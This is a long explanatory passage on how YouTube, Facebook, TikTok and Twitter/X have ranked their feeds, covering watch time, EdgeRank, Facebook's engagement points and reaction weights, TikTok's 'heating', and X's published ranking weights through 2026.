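YouTube began adding measures of satisfaction to its recommendations in 2015. In a 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow wrote that he had stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To identify such cases, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer a survey, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given, and engineers check it against survey answers withheld from its training.

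By 2019, YouTube also had an internal metric called "quality watch time", which was meant to reward videos that did more than hold people's attention. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported that the company had not yet decided how it would work. They quoted Becca Lewis, a Stanford University researcher, who objected to relying on viewers' own judgments. People who choose to watch extreme videos often like them. Recent videos on Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 likes for every dislike.

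In his post, Goodrow similarly concedes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube returned to human judgment for such videos. In January 2019, it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. Its examples included fake miracle cures and false claims about the September 11 attacks. The change would affect less than 1% of videos, all of which would stay on the site.

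Evaluators judge whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and whether the speaker has the expertise the subject needs. Doctors help with health videos. A model learns to imitate these judgments and applies them across the site. According to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*, the evaluators train on the same public guidelines that Google uses for web search. Editorial judgment thus returned to YouTube, but where the coolhunters had looked for individual videos to promote, the evaluators mostly supply examples for software that identifies videos to hold back.

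YouTube no longer says that it optimizes for "watch time, and only watch time". The system predicts satisfaction from clicks, watch time, surveys, shares, likes and dislikes, and the evaluators' standards can override all of these signals. Goodrow wrote that there is no set formula to publish because the importance of each signal varies from person to person. In a 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, a speaker from YouTube said that the company already used a version of Google's Gemini language model, adapted to process videos as well as words, to find candidate videos to recommend, and was experimenting with using it to rank them.

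### Did watch time promote extreme videos?

Critics inside and outside YouTube said that rewarding watch time promoted false and extremist videos. MediaPost's *How YouTube's big goal backfired* lists popular videos that embarrassed the company, including one with over seven million views which claimed that "every cancer can be cured in weeks". Corby-Tuech's *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* collects personal accounts, including that of the writer Zeynep Tufekci. After she watched Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube for an article in 2016, the site began suggesting white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. Corby-Tuech also quotes a Bloomberg report that around early 2018 an employee grouped "alt-right" videos into an imaginary category and found that its engagement rivaled that of music, sports and gaming.

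These accounts show that YouTube recommended such videos to some people and that many people watched them. They don't show how often people watched because of a recommendation, or whether viewers already agreed with the videos. In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, the political scientist Kevin Munger called the theory that the algorithm leads people down a "rabbit hole" incomplete and potentially misleading.

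Goodrow replied in 2021 that borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average, that flat-earth videos get few views, and that independent studies had found viewers' political choices on YouTube matched their habits elsewhere online. The averages don't settle much, because a personalized system can recommend a video to the few people who will watch it for an hour, even if it doesn't appeal to most. Those few are the people critics worry about. Studies of the site after 2019 can't settle the matter either, because YouTube had by then started recommending these videos less.

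YouTube reported that demoting borderline videos in 2019 led to a 70% drop in the time US viewers spent on recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube decides which videos count as borderline, so the figure partly measures how well it enforced its own label, and it doesn't measure whether the videos changed anyone's mind. Still, a cut that large means the earlier system, even with its satisfaction surveys, had been recommending far more of these videos than the company later thought acceptable.

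## Facebook's News Feed: from a three-part formula to engagement points

Facebook's News Feed, the scrolling page of posts on the site's home page, never had editors. Employees first ranked posts using settings they adjusted by hand, then a short formula, and from about 2011 a machine-learning model. Throughout, people at the company decided how much each kind of user action should count. In 2018 they made a substantial comment worth 30 likes, and internal documents leaked in 2021 describe the results. Facebook did hire journalists for a much smaller feature, a list of trending topics, but dismissed them in 2016 after accusations of political bias.

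### Knobs and EdgeRank

Facebook launched News Feed in September 2006. Chris Cox, who became Facebook's vice president of product, later said that ranking at first meant "turning knobs". According to MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*, he and a co-worker would rank photos a little higher or another kind of post lower, often after angry emails from users.

As businesses and clubs joined the site and feeds filled up, Facebook moved to a formula called EdgeRank. An "edge" is an interaction with an item, such as posting it, liking it or commenting on it, and The Next Web (2011) explains that every new interaction adds another edge. To score an item for a particular user, the software adds up its edges:

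$$\text{score} = \sum_{e} u_e \times w_e \times d_e$$

Here $u_e$ is affinity, or how close the user is to whoever made the edge. The weight $w_e$ depends on the type of action, and the decay factor $d_e$ shrinks as the action gets older. Facebook didn't publish the values it used, so the ones below are invented.

| Interaction | Affinity | Weight | Decay | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's sister posted a photo yesterday | 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
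| A close friend commented on it an hour ago | 0.8 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.16 |
| An acquaintance posted a photo an hour ago | 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Ten strangers have just liked the acquaintance's photo | 0.1 each | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A newest-first feed would put the acquaintance's photo on top. EdgeRank ranks the sister's photo higher, by 3.06 to 1.36, but only because of the friend's comment. Without that comment, the sister's photo would score 0.90 and come second.

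Facebook's staff could check this sum by hand, but outsiders had to guess the values. The Daily Beast ran a study in 2010 to find out how the formula worked, and The Next Web relied on its results.

### A hundred thousand weights

Facebook dropped EdgeRank around the start of 2011. In 2013 Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager for News Feed ranking, told MarTech that its machine-learned replacement had as many as "100,000 individual weights". Affinity, weight and decay still mattered, but he said other things were equally important.

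The 100,000 weights were used to predict what a user would do, like the weights in Google's ad system, whereas the $w$ in EdgeRank set how much a comment should count compared with a like. Backstrom said the software estimated the chance that the user would like each story and the chance that the user would hide it, then determined whether showing it would be "a net positive". It also used other people's reactions. If Facebook showed a post to 100 users and only a couple interacted with it, the software might not show it to anyone else. It might also show more text to people with slow internet connections.

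By then the typical user had about 1,500 stories waiting at each visit. Many people didn't know that Facebook was choosing among these stories. In a study from MIT's Center for Civic Media, cited in Hatmaker's *EdgeRank is dead, and other updates about the Facebook News Feed algorithm*, 62.5% of participants didn't know or weren't sure that any rules governed the feed. Facebook did offer a button that put the newest posts first.

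The company published a fuller account of its system in 2021, in an engineering post by Facebook (2021) and a simpler version by Lada, Wang and Yan, in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* The software works in stages:

1. It gathers the posts that friends, groups and pages have shared with the user since the last visit. It adds older posts the user never saw, and seen posts that have since started a conversation among friends. This comes to more than 1,000 posts per user per day on average.
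2. It checks whether any of them are problematic enough to need special treatment, and a lightweight model narrows the list to about 500.
3. Neural networks predict how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each post, and a formula combines the predictions into one score.
4. A final pass adds variety, for example by separating videos that would otherwise appear in a row.

The third stage uses the same weighted sum that decided between posts A and B, except that the weights can differ from person to person. Someone who expresses approval by liking things might get a higher weight on likes. In the engineers' example, an imaginary user named Juan is more likely to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to share the article. To settle such cases, Facebook surveyed users about whether a post was "worth their time" and gave more weight to the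 actions that people described as meaningful.

Facebook had been using surveys to correct its engagement data for years. In 2013 it trained a model on survey answers to recognize high-quality posts from pages, using more than a thousand factors, and added the result to each post's score. Engadget's *Facebook tweaks your News Feed to show more relevant stories* (2016) describes a later change meant to help posts that people find interesting but don't want to like or comment on. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) says the company asked people to list their closest friends, looked for patterns such as appearing in the same photos, and used those patterns to predict whose posts other users would want to see. The company still had to decide how to rank posts when survey answers and engagement data disagreed.

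### Trending Topics and the claim of neutrality

In 2014, Facebook introduced Trending, a list of popular news topics separate from the main feed. Software proposed the topics, and contractors in New York, most of them professional journalists, decided which ones to accept and wrote short descriptions. Many proposals were clickbait or unconnected to any news. One contractor told Slate (2016) that about 20 of every 50 proposed topics matched real, verifiable events.

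In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported claims by former contractors that Facebook's Trending Topics team routinely left out conservative topics that were popular on the site, and that managers had told them to add other stories by hand. John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Facebook to explain. Facebook replied in *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics* (Stretch, 2016) that an internal investigation had found no systematic bias but couldn't rule out isolated or unintentional cases. According to eWeek's *Facebook to Thune*, the company had examined 3,000 decisions and found that reviewers accepted liberal and conservative topics at "virtually identical" rates.

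Equal rates are decent evidence against a deliberate policy of exclusion. They would not reveal bias if the conservative topics in the queue were better supported than the liberal ones, or if the software never proposed some topics at all. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations* also notes that, before July 2015, Facebook's guidance held back topics that major news outlets hadn't covered. So a popular story that began on smaller conservative sites could have appeared late, whatever the reviewer's politics.

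Stretch announced that Facebook would stop using lists of news outlets to find topics, confirm them or judge their importance. This change made Trending rely less on other newsrooms' judgment, but it also removed a way to check whether a story was true.

On August 26, Facebook dismissed the whole team. Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news* reports that the team had 15 to 18 members, who learned at 4 p.m. that they had to leave the building by 5. The Atlantic, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously*, counted 26, including seven copyeditors. In *Search FYI*, Facebook explained that summarizing topics by hand would make it hard to offer Trending in more countries. It said it had always hoped to automate the work but was doing so sooner because of the complaints. It also said the change would let its team make "fewer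 individual decisions about topics", and called Facebook "a platform for all ideas".

Live tests had favored the software at Amazon and Yahoo, but Facebook's tests seem to have gone against it. A contractor told Slate that when the company tried the simplified version on small groups, feedback from employees and the public was "overwhelmingly negative". The contractor described misspelled headlines and wildly wrong counts of how many people were discussing a topic. The contractor had just lost a job to this version and was probably somewhat bitter, but two former colleagues who spoke to Slate separately agreed that the software was far from ready.

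That weekend, Trending promoted a false story from Endingthefed.com claiming that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly as a "traitor" for supporting Hillary Clinton. Millions of people probably saw the story before Facebook took it down.

A person had approved the topic. Facebook had replaced the journalists with a new review team, and a spokeswoman told Slate that the topic met the team's guidelines because there were enough relevant articles and posts about it. A hoax that spreads widely will easily meet that standard. One of the dismissed contractors said that curators could previously replace a poor source with a better one, but in the new version they could only approve or reject a topic. Poynter (2016) reports that two Washington Post journalists who followed Trending for the first three weeks of September found four more fake stories. Nobody seems to have made a comparable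 count from when journalists ran Trending.

*Removing Trending From Facebook* (Hardiman, 2018) announced the end of the feature in June 2018. Trending had reached only five countries and produced less than 1.5% of clicks from Facebook to news publishers. Firing a couple of dozen contractors from so small a product seems unlikely to have mattered to the company's revenue. The Star's *Facebook changes 'trending' feature to rely less on human editors* (2016) described the automation as Facebook's latest attempt to stress its neutrality. Facebook wanted fewer editorial decisions to defend, such as an editor's rejection of a topic.

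### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook had promised in June 2016 to put friends and family first in the main feed, and in January 2018 it went further. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told users that he was changing his product teams' goal from "helping you find relevant content" to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Writing for the News Feed team in *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) said the software would prioritize posts that sparked conversations between people. Zuckerberg said research showed that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, and he expected time on the site to fall.

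The documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021 point to another motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff never established why, but they feared that users might eventually leave. An employee connected both motives in an internal training video, speaking of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and adding that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

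Facebook scored the new goal, which staff called MSI, with points:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

An insult could earn the same 30 points as a note of sympathy to a friend whose dog had died, though that score may be about right for the note, since a comment takes more effort than a like. In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook about a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant and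 no share included text, the shares and comments would be worth 545,000 points before multipliers, as much as 545,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, which gave Peretti a reason to complain, but Facebook's own data scientists took his complaint seriously. They wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

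European political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. An internal report from April 2019 described a Polish party whose social media managers estimated that the new algorithm had shifted their posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and they had a reason to blame the algorithm for their attacks. But the accounts were also unflattering to the parties, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. A separate finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% is weaker evidence, because the 15 months it covers began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, before the ranking change.

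The change worked by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on the site had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. People also found posts from close friends more meaningful and trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances. Yet when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

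The data scientists eventually focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI". It raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A user might therefore see a post because strangers, rather than friends and family, were expected to respond to it. In early tests, lowering this factor for political and health posts reduced the spread of false posts on those topics, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

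Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other subjects. After briefing Zuckerberg that April, she told colleagues that he was open to testing it but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This condition made the metric very hard to correct, because Stepanov's team was arguing that some of the interactions MSI counted were harmful, and removing them would lower MSI.

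### The angry reaction

In 2016 Facebook added emoji reactions for love, laughter, surprise, sadness and anger. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article based on the leaked documents, that from 2017 each reaction counted as much as five likes. Facebook told the news site Mashable that it was weighting reactions only "a little more than likes". Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took slightly more effort than a like and showed a stronger feeling. One employee warned early on that favoring controversial posts might let in more spam and clickbait.

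Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something. The software would then show them more posts like it.

The Cato Institute objected to the Post's emphasis because people clicked "love" far more often than "angry". Weekly totals from a 2020 document show the same pattern. The right-hand column shows those totals with the 2017 weights applied.

| Reaction | Clicks per week | Points |
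|---|---|---|
| Like | 63 billion | 63 billion |
| Love | 11 billion | 55 billion |
| Angry | 0.43 billion | 2.1 billion |

Anger supplied less than 2% of these points, so it can't have driven the feed as a whole. But in 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, low-quality news and posts against vaccines. Suppose a false health story gets 100 likes and 200 angry reactions, while a family photo gets 300 likes. If a like is worth one point and an angry reaction five, the story scores 1,100 points to the photo's 300. It would score only 100 if angry reactions were worth nothing.

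In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four times that of a like. The following year, staff proposed lower weights for the reactions that appeared most often on toxic posts, but executives rejected the plan at the last minute. An employee later wrote that caution had prevailed, which meant treating all emotions the same. Some staff had doubts about penalizing anger, which one said might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. The decision also resembles the one about Trending, since equal weights looked neutral and spared Facebook from defending a distinction. Equal weighting was still a choice, and the data scientists had found that it favored worse posts.

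In 2020, after research found that users disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes each. That September it cut anger to zero and raised love and sadness to two. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site didn't change. The improvement may not be entirely due to the change to anger, because Facebook adjusted other weights around the same time. For example, it stopped counting one-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. But by then, giving weight to anger doesn't seem to have been increasing engagement.

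Other weights were much larger. To encourage live video, Facebook let the weight for live video go as high as 600. According to an internal document, this caused several low-quality videos to spread extremely rapidly. The company capped the weight at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

Facebook's safeguards could also fail on posts with very high scores. The company sometimes responded to a harmful post by halving its score. The average score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. A post with a score that high stayed at the top of the feed even after the score was halved.

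### Facebook's defense

Before the leaks, Clegg (2021) argued on Facebook's behalf in *You and the Algorithm* that critics wrongly portray people as powerless victims of machines. In *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, Newton pressed him on his claim that "Facebook's systems are not designed to reward provocative content", since many of the most popular pages looked polarizing. Clegg accepted that the company needed to publish more data. His claim is probably true of Facebook's intentions, but the leaked documents concern what the system rewarded in practice.

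In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) accused the newspaper of attributing "egregiously false motives" to Facebook's staff. The documents partly support him. Employees discussed users' well-being, and the company went ahead with a change it expected to reduce time on the site. Backstrom, by then a vice president, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, which is why Facebook had a team to catch them.

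As its other main argument, the company pointed out in an internal memo, written in anticipation of the reporting, that American polarization began rising decades before social media and has fallen in several countries where social media is popular. This is a good reply to the claim that Facebook is the chief cause of polarization, but it doesn't answer the narrower charge by the company's data scientists that the 2018 formula gave more reach to angry and false posts and encouraged publishers and parties to produce them. Polarization could fall in a country for other reasons while its politicians' posts grew nastier. Experiments on users' feeds during the 2020 US election later tested some of these effects directly.

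In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the company had concluded that the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. Stepanov had proposed a similar fix nearly a year and a half earlier.

### The feed in 2026

Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in late 2021, still describes much the same process. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, explains that software gathers posts from a user's friends, groups and pages, picks about 500, makes predictions about them and orders them by a relevance score. The predictions include whether the user will scroll past a post, open it in full screen or click to see who liked it.

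In a longer description, Meta says it uses more than 100 prediction models. A predicted angry reaction now lowers a post's score. Some of the models Meta uses most predict how likely a user is to "meaningfully interact" with a post and how many further comments or replies the post will get if the user comments on it or shares it. The latter prediction seems very similar to downstream MSI. Meta also uses surveys to predict whether a user will find the post worth their time, but this prediction belongs to a group it uses less often. These descriptions list what the models predict but not how many points each prediction is worth.

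The biggest difference from 2018 is that Meta now mixes in recommended posts from accounts that users don't follow. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the software predicts how long someone will look at each of these posts and whether they will like it, share it or take a screenshot. Zuckerberg had justified the points system as a way to get people talking to their friends instead of passively watching. Users can still see posts from only the accounts they follow, newest first, in a separate tab.

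## Twitter, TikTok and X: from newest first to fully learned ranking

Twitter once showed tweets only in newest-first order, but it began ranking them in 2016. TikTok then became hugely popular with a feed that hardly depended on whom its users followed. In 2026, Twitter's successor, X, announced that it had removed every hand-engineered feature from its ranking system, although employees still set dozens of numbers that determine what the system favors.

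### Twitter's 2016 timeline

At first, people on Twitter saw only posts from accounts they followed. Retweets later let a post also pass from one group of followers to the next. Narayanan writes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that posts spread almost entirely this way until 2016. Users could account for every tweet in their feeds, because someone they followed had written or retweeted it.

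Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in February 2016. It said people followed hundreds or even thousands of accounts and were missing important tweets. Some users had already protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, but the first version changed fairly little. Software picked some tweets the user was likely to care about and put them at the top, newest first, with the rest below, also newest first. The feature was optional at first and became the default within weeks, though users could turn it off.

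Twitter reported that people who used the feature tweeted and retweeted more. This is weak evidence that the feature caused the increase if they had switched it on themselves, because the most enthusiastic users are probably the most likely to try a new setting. The increase also doesn't show whether they liked what they saw, which later experiments on Twitter's users examined.

### A feed without friends

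Twitter's ranked timeline still started from the accounts a person had chosen to follow. TikTok, the short-video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, could fill a newcomer's feed before they had followed anyone. It shows one video at a time, so it gets data on a user's tastes from every video they watch or swipe away.

Followers therefore matter much less to people who make videos for TikTok, and the popularity of their videos varies more. Narayanan cites a 2022 paper that found that an account's most viewed video on TikTok was on average 64 times as popular as its median video, compared with 40 times on YouTube.

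In December 2021 The New York Times reported on an internal document in which TikTok's engineers explained the system to colleagues. It gave a simplified formula for scoring a video:

$$\text{score} = P_{\text{like}} V_{\text{like}} + P_{\text{comment}} V_{\text{comment}} + E_{\text{playtime}} V_{\text{playtime}} + P_{\text{play}} V_{\text{play}}$$

Each $P$ is the predicted chance of an action, and $E$ is the expected watch time. The $V$ terms are probably the values TikTok places on each action and on watch time. This is the same kind of weighted sum that Facebook used, with watch time, the measure YouTube used, as one of the terms. According to the document, TikTok's ultimate goal was more daily users, which it pursued by optimizing for retention (whether people come back) and time spent.

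TikTok's real formula was more complicated. TikTok says in its public documentation that watching a video to the end is a strong signal. That signal would favor the one-minute guide to tying a bow tie over the ten-minute video that Goodrow preferred at YouTube. Narayanan points out that videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate TikTok after it allowed longer ones, which suggests that completion had a large weight in the ranking.

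TikTok probably differed from its rivals more in its pool of videos than in its formula, which isn't unusual enough to explain the app's success. TikTok could choose from everything on the app, while its rivals mostly ranked what a user's friends had posted.

### Heating

TikTok's staff also chose some videos by hand. Forbes reported in January 2023, based on internal documents and employee interviews, that staff at TikTok and ByteDance could "heat" a video, pushing it into people's feeds until it reached a set number of views. They had used this to win over influencers and brands. Some employees had broken company rules by heating their own accounts or those of people close to them.

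According to one of the documents, heated videos accounted for 1% to 2% of all daily views. TikTok told Forbes that it promoted some videos to add variety and introduce new creators, and that these made up about 0.002% of videos in the feed. Both figures could be right if TikTok counted each video once, however often it was viewed. The average heated video would then have had 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. If TikTok was counting views, the figures conflict, unless they cover different countries or periods.

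Heating is editorial judgment when someone picks a video for its quality, but it can also be a sales tool, used to please a brand. Viewers couldn't tell the difference because heated videos carried no label. YouTube's coolhunters had at least put their picks in a box marked "Featured Videos" and explained some of them on a blog.

### The code Twitter published in 2023

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and released much of its recommendation code on March 31, 2023. By then about half the tweets in the main feed, called For You, came from accounts that the user didn't follow. Twitter explained how its software built the feed:

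1. It gathers about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of tweets. For accounts the user follows, a model estimates how likely the user and the author are to interact. To find tweets from strangers, the software checks what the people a user follows have engaged with, and matches users to tweets through some 145,000 communities that form around influential accounts.
2. A neural network takes in thousands of features of each tweet, its author and the user, and predicts ten kinds of engagement. A weighted sum turns these predictions into a score.
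3. Hand-written rules then adjust the list, for example by removing accounts the user has blocked and breaking up runs of tweets by the same author.

The weights were in a separate repository for machine-learning code. Partridge, in *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works*, lists them.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reply that the tweet's author then engages with | 75 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Visit to the author's profile, with a like or reply there | 12 |
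| Opening the conversation and liking or replying in it | 11 |
| Opening the conversation and staying for two minutes | 10 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Asking to see less, or muting or blocking the author | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics repeated an interpretation from the day of the release that one reply counted as much as 27 retweets, double the figure in this table. Twitter updated the file soon afterward, so both figures may have been correct when written.

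The weights in Twitter's code aren't enough to show that controversial content systematically outranks agreeable content, which is what *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an online guide to the code, concludes from them. People reply much less often than they click "like", so a high weight on replies may do little more than keep them from having almost no effect on the sum. Determining whether controversial tweets came out ahead would also require the predictions, which Twitter didn't publish.

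### What outsiders could learn from it

Twitter withheld the trained model and its training data, citing users' safety and privacy. igorbrigadir's guide *awesome twitter algo* adds that the code for ads and for trust and safety also stayed closed. Outsiders could see how much a predicted reply counted toward a tweet's score, but they couldn't calculate the score of any tweet. Yet on the day of the release, Musk promised that anyone interested would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what Twitter would probably show users, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026).

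The code did reveal some decisions that Twitter hadn't advertised. In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan noted that the software multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Twitter's sales page had mentioned priority only for subscribers' replies. The effect on readership depends on which other tweets are competing and on how people respond, so quadrupling a tweet's score doesn't necessarily quadruple its readers, and only Twitter could measure the difference.

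Publishing the weights also didn't commit Twitter to using them. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, engineers could set each one anywhere between −10,000 and 10,000 without releasing new code. Critics have accused Musk of raising his own reach and that of his allies. A rule that does this could show up in the published code, but not finding one wouldn't clear him. Given what Narayanan found in the release, it seems too harsh to dismiss the whole thing as a political declaration, as a critic quoted by Fortune (2023) did.

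### "Every single hand-engineered feature"

Musk renamed the company X in July 2023. He had promised frequent updates to the public code, but X left it largely untouched until September 2025. On January 10, 2026 he made a new promise, reported by PPC Land, to publish a new algorithm within a week and update it every month. The code appeared on January 20. Musk's AI company, xAI, had built the new system, and its introduction to the code stated:

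> We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system.

The same sentence was still there when the company updated the code on May 15, in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026).

A feature here is an input that an engineer has defined, such as how often a user liked an author's tweets in the past month. The 2023 model used thousands of them. The new model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and xAI adapted it from the published code of its language model Grok-1. Instead of the sequence of words that a chatbot processes, Phoenix processes a sequence of the user's past actions, such as liking one post and replying to another, and predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post. Training determines which parts of that history help with the prediction, so engineers don't have to decide in advance that last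 month's likes matter.

In the published code, the ranking model relies on the user's past engagement, and a separate service handles tasks such as detecting spam and sorting posts into categories, although Musk had said in October 2025 that Grok would "literally read every post". Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubted that releasing part of the code would make things clearer, because Grok's role in the ranking was uncertain.

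xAI's claim is about the inputs to the predictions. A weighted sum still turns the predictions into a score, as it did in 2023, and people choose the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) focuses on this step because a platform can easily change it. The weights were also what X had left out. When helloai went through the May code, which included a small trained model for people to experiment with, the numbers were still missing.

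### The August weights

X published the weights on August 13, 2026, along with its code for training Phoenix and for limiting the visibility of posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the main weights. A like was still worth 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5. Copying a post's link to share it elsewhere had the highest positive weight, at 20. A report counted for −234.

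The lower weight on replies reduces the advantage of posts that start arguments. The probabilities below are invented, and the scores count only likes and replies.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with 2023 weights | Score with 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| A provocative opinion | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.086 | 0.035 |

The opinion's lead shrinks from 83% to 17%, and the joke would rank above the opinion if the reply weight fell below 3.75. The effect on real feeds could differ, since X replaced the model as well as the weights.

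X's ranking code multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will like a post by 0.5, and the chance that they will report it by −234. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post, that adds 0.01 to the score, and a chance of reporting it a thousand times smaller subtracts about 0.005. For a typical post, predicted reports therefore take away less than half of what predicted likes add. People soon misread the weights as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and the next day X's engineers added an explanation to the code.

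### The rules that remained

Many written rules still apply after the weighted sum. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author read the code with the help of AI, describes several. The software multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. It can also lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth place in the feed. When several posts by one author are competing, the $k$th keeps only a fraction of its score:

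$$m_k = 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5^{\,k-1}$$

The first post keeps all of its score, the second 62.5% and the third about 44%. No training produced these numbers.

X added another such rule in July 2026, when it began boosting posts between people who follow each other (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). For original posts, the code raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20. If the provocative opinion in the table came from a mutual follower, its score would rise from 0.035 to 0.125, while the same boost would raise the joke's score only to 0.060. The rule resembles the affinity term in Facebook's EdgeRank, and X introduced it six months after announcing the end of hand-engineered features. It is technically a weight, but it serves much the same purpose as a feature.

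Other rules decide whether a post can appear at all. X labels posts for problems such as spam, hateful content and impersonation. A post with certain labels can still reach the author's followers, but X won't recommend it to anyone else. One label, reserved for emergencies, puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. According to Social Media Today, X also began testing a tool that lets some users download the labels it has applied to their accounts and posts.

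Outsiders learned far more from the August release than from the 2023 one about what X was trying to promote, but they couldn't use it to reproduce a feed. According to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, X held back the live model's learned parameters, the ad auction and several of the thresholds for applying labels. Anyone with Phoenix's predictions for two posts could now work out most of why one ranked above the other, but only X had those predictions.

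Outsiders also had to trust that X ran the code it published. In July Musk had promised to open the company's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matched the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August release covered only part of the codebase.

By October the published weights risked going out of date. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that Musk described new models to predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read it to the end. X didn't say when it would introduce them or how much they would count. In the August weights, each predicted second of viewing was worth 0.004, so 125 seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. If X raises the weight on viewing time, long posts will gain on short ones, just as long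 videos gained when YouTube began counting minutes.

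## Experiments comparing editors, newest-first feeds and engagement ranking

Published weights show what a platform is trying to promote, but not how people respond to it. To find out, researchers give similar people different feeds and compare the results. In most of these trials, people used engagement-ranked feeds more than newest-first ones. Their political findings differ, partly because each trial changed something different about the feed.

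### Editors and an algorithm on a German news site

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019), in *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, registered a large randomized experiment run with a major German news outlet from December 2017 to April 2018. The experiment compared how much readers engaged with articles chosen by a human editor and with automated recommendations. It also examined how the result depended on what the software knew about each reader.

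The algorithm could beat the editor if it had enough data. In the 2020 version of their paper, Claussen and colleagues report that the editor did better when the algorithm had little data about a reader and when news was breaking. In the 2021 version, *The Editor and the Algorithm*, they report that data on the individual reader helped much more than aggregate data, though the benefit of more data soon diminished.

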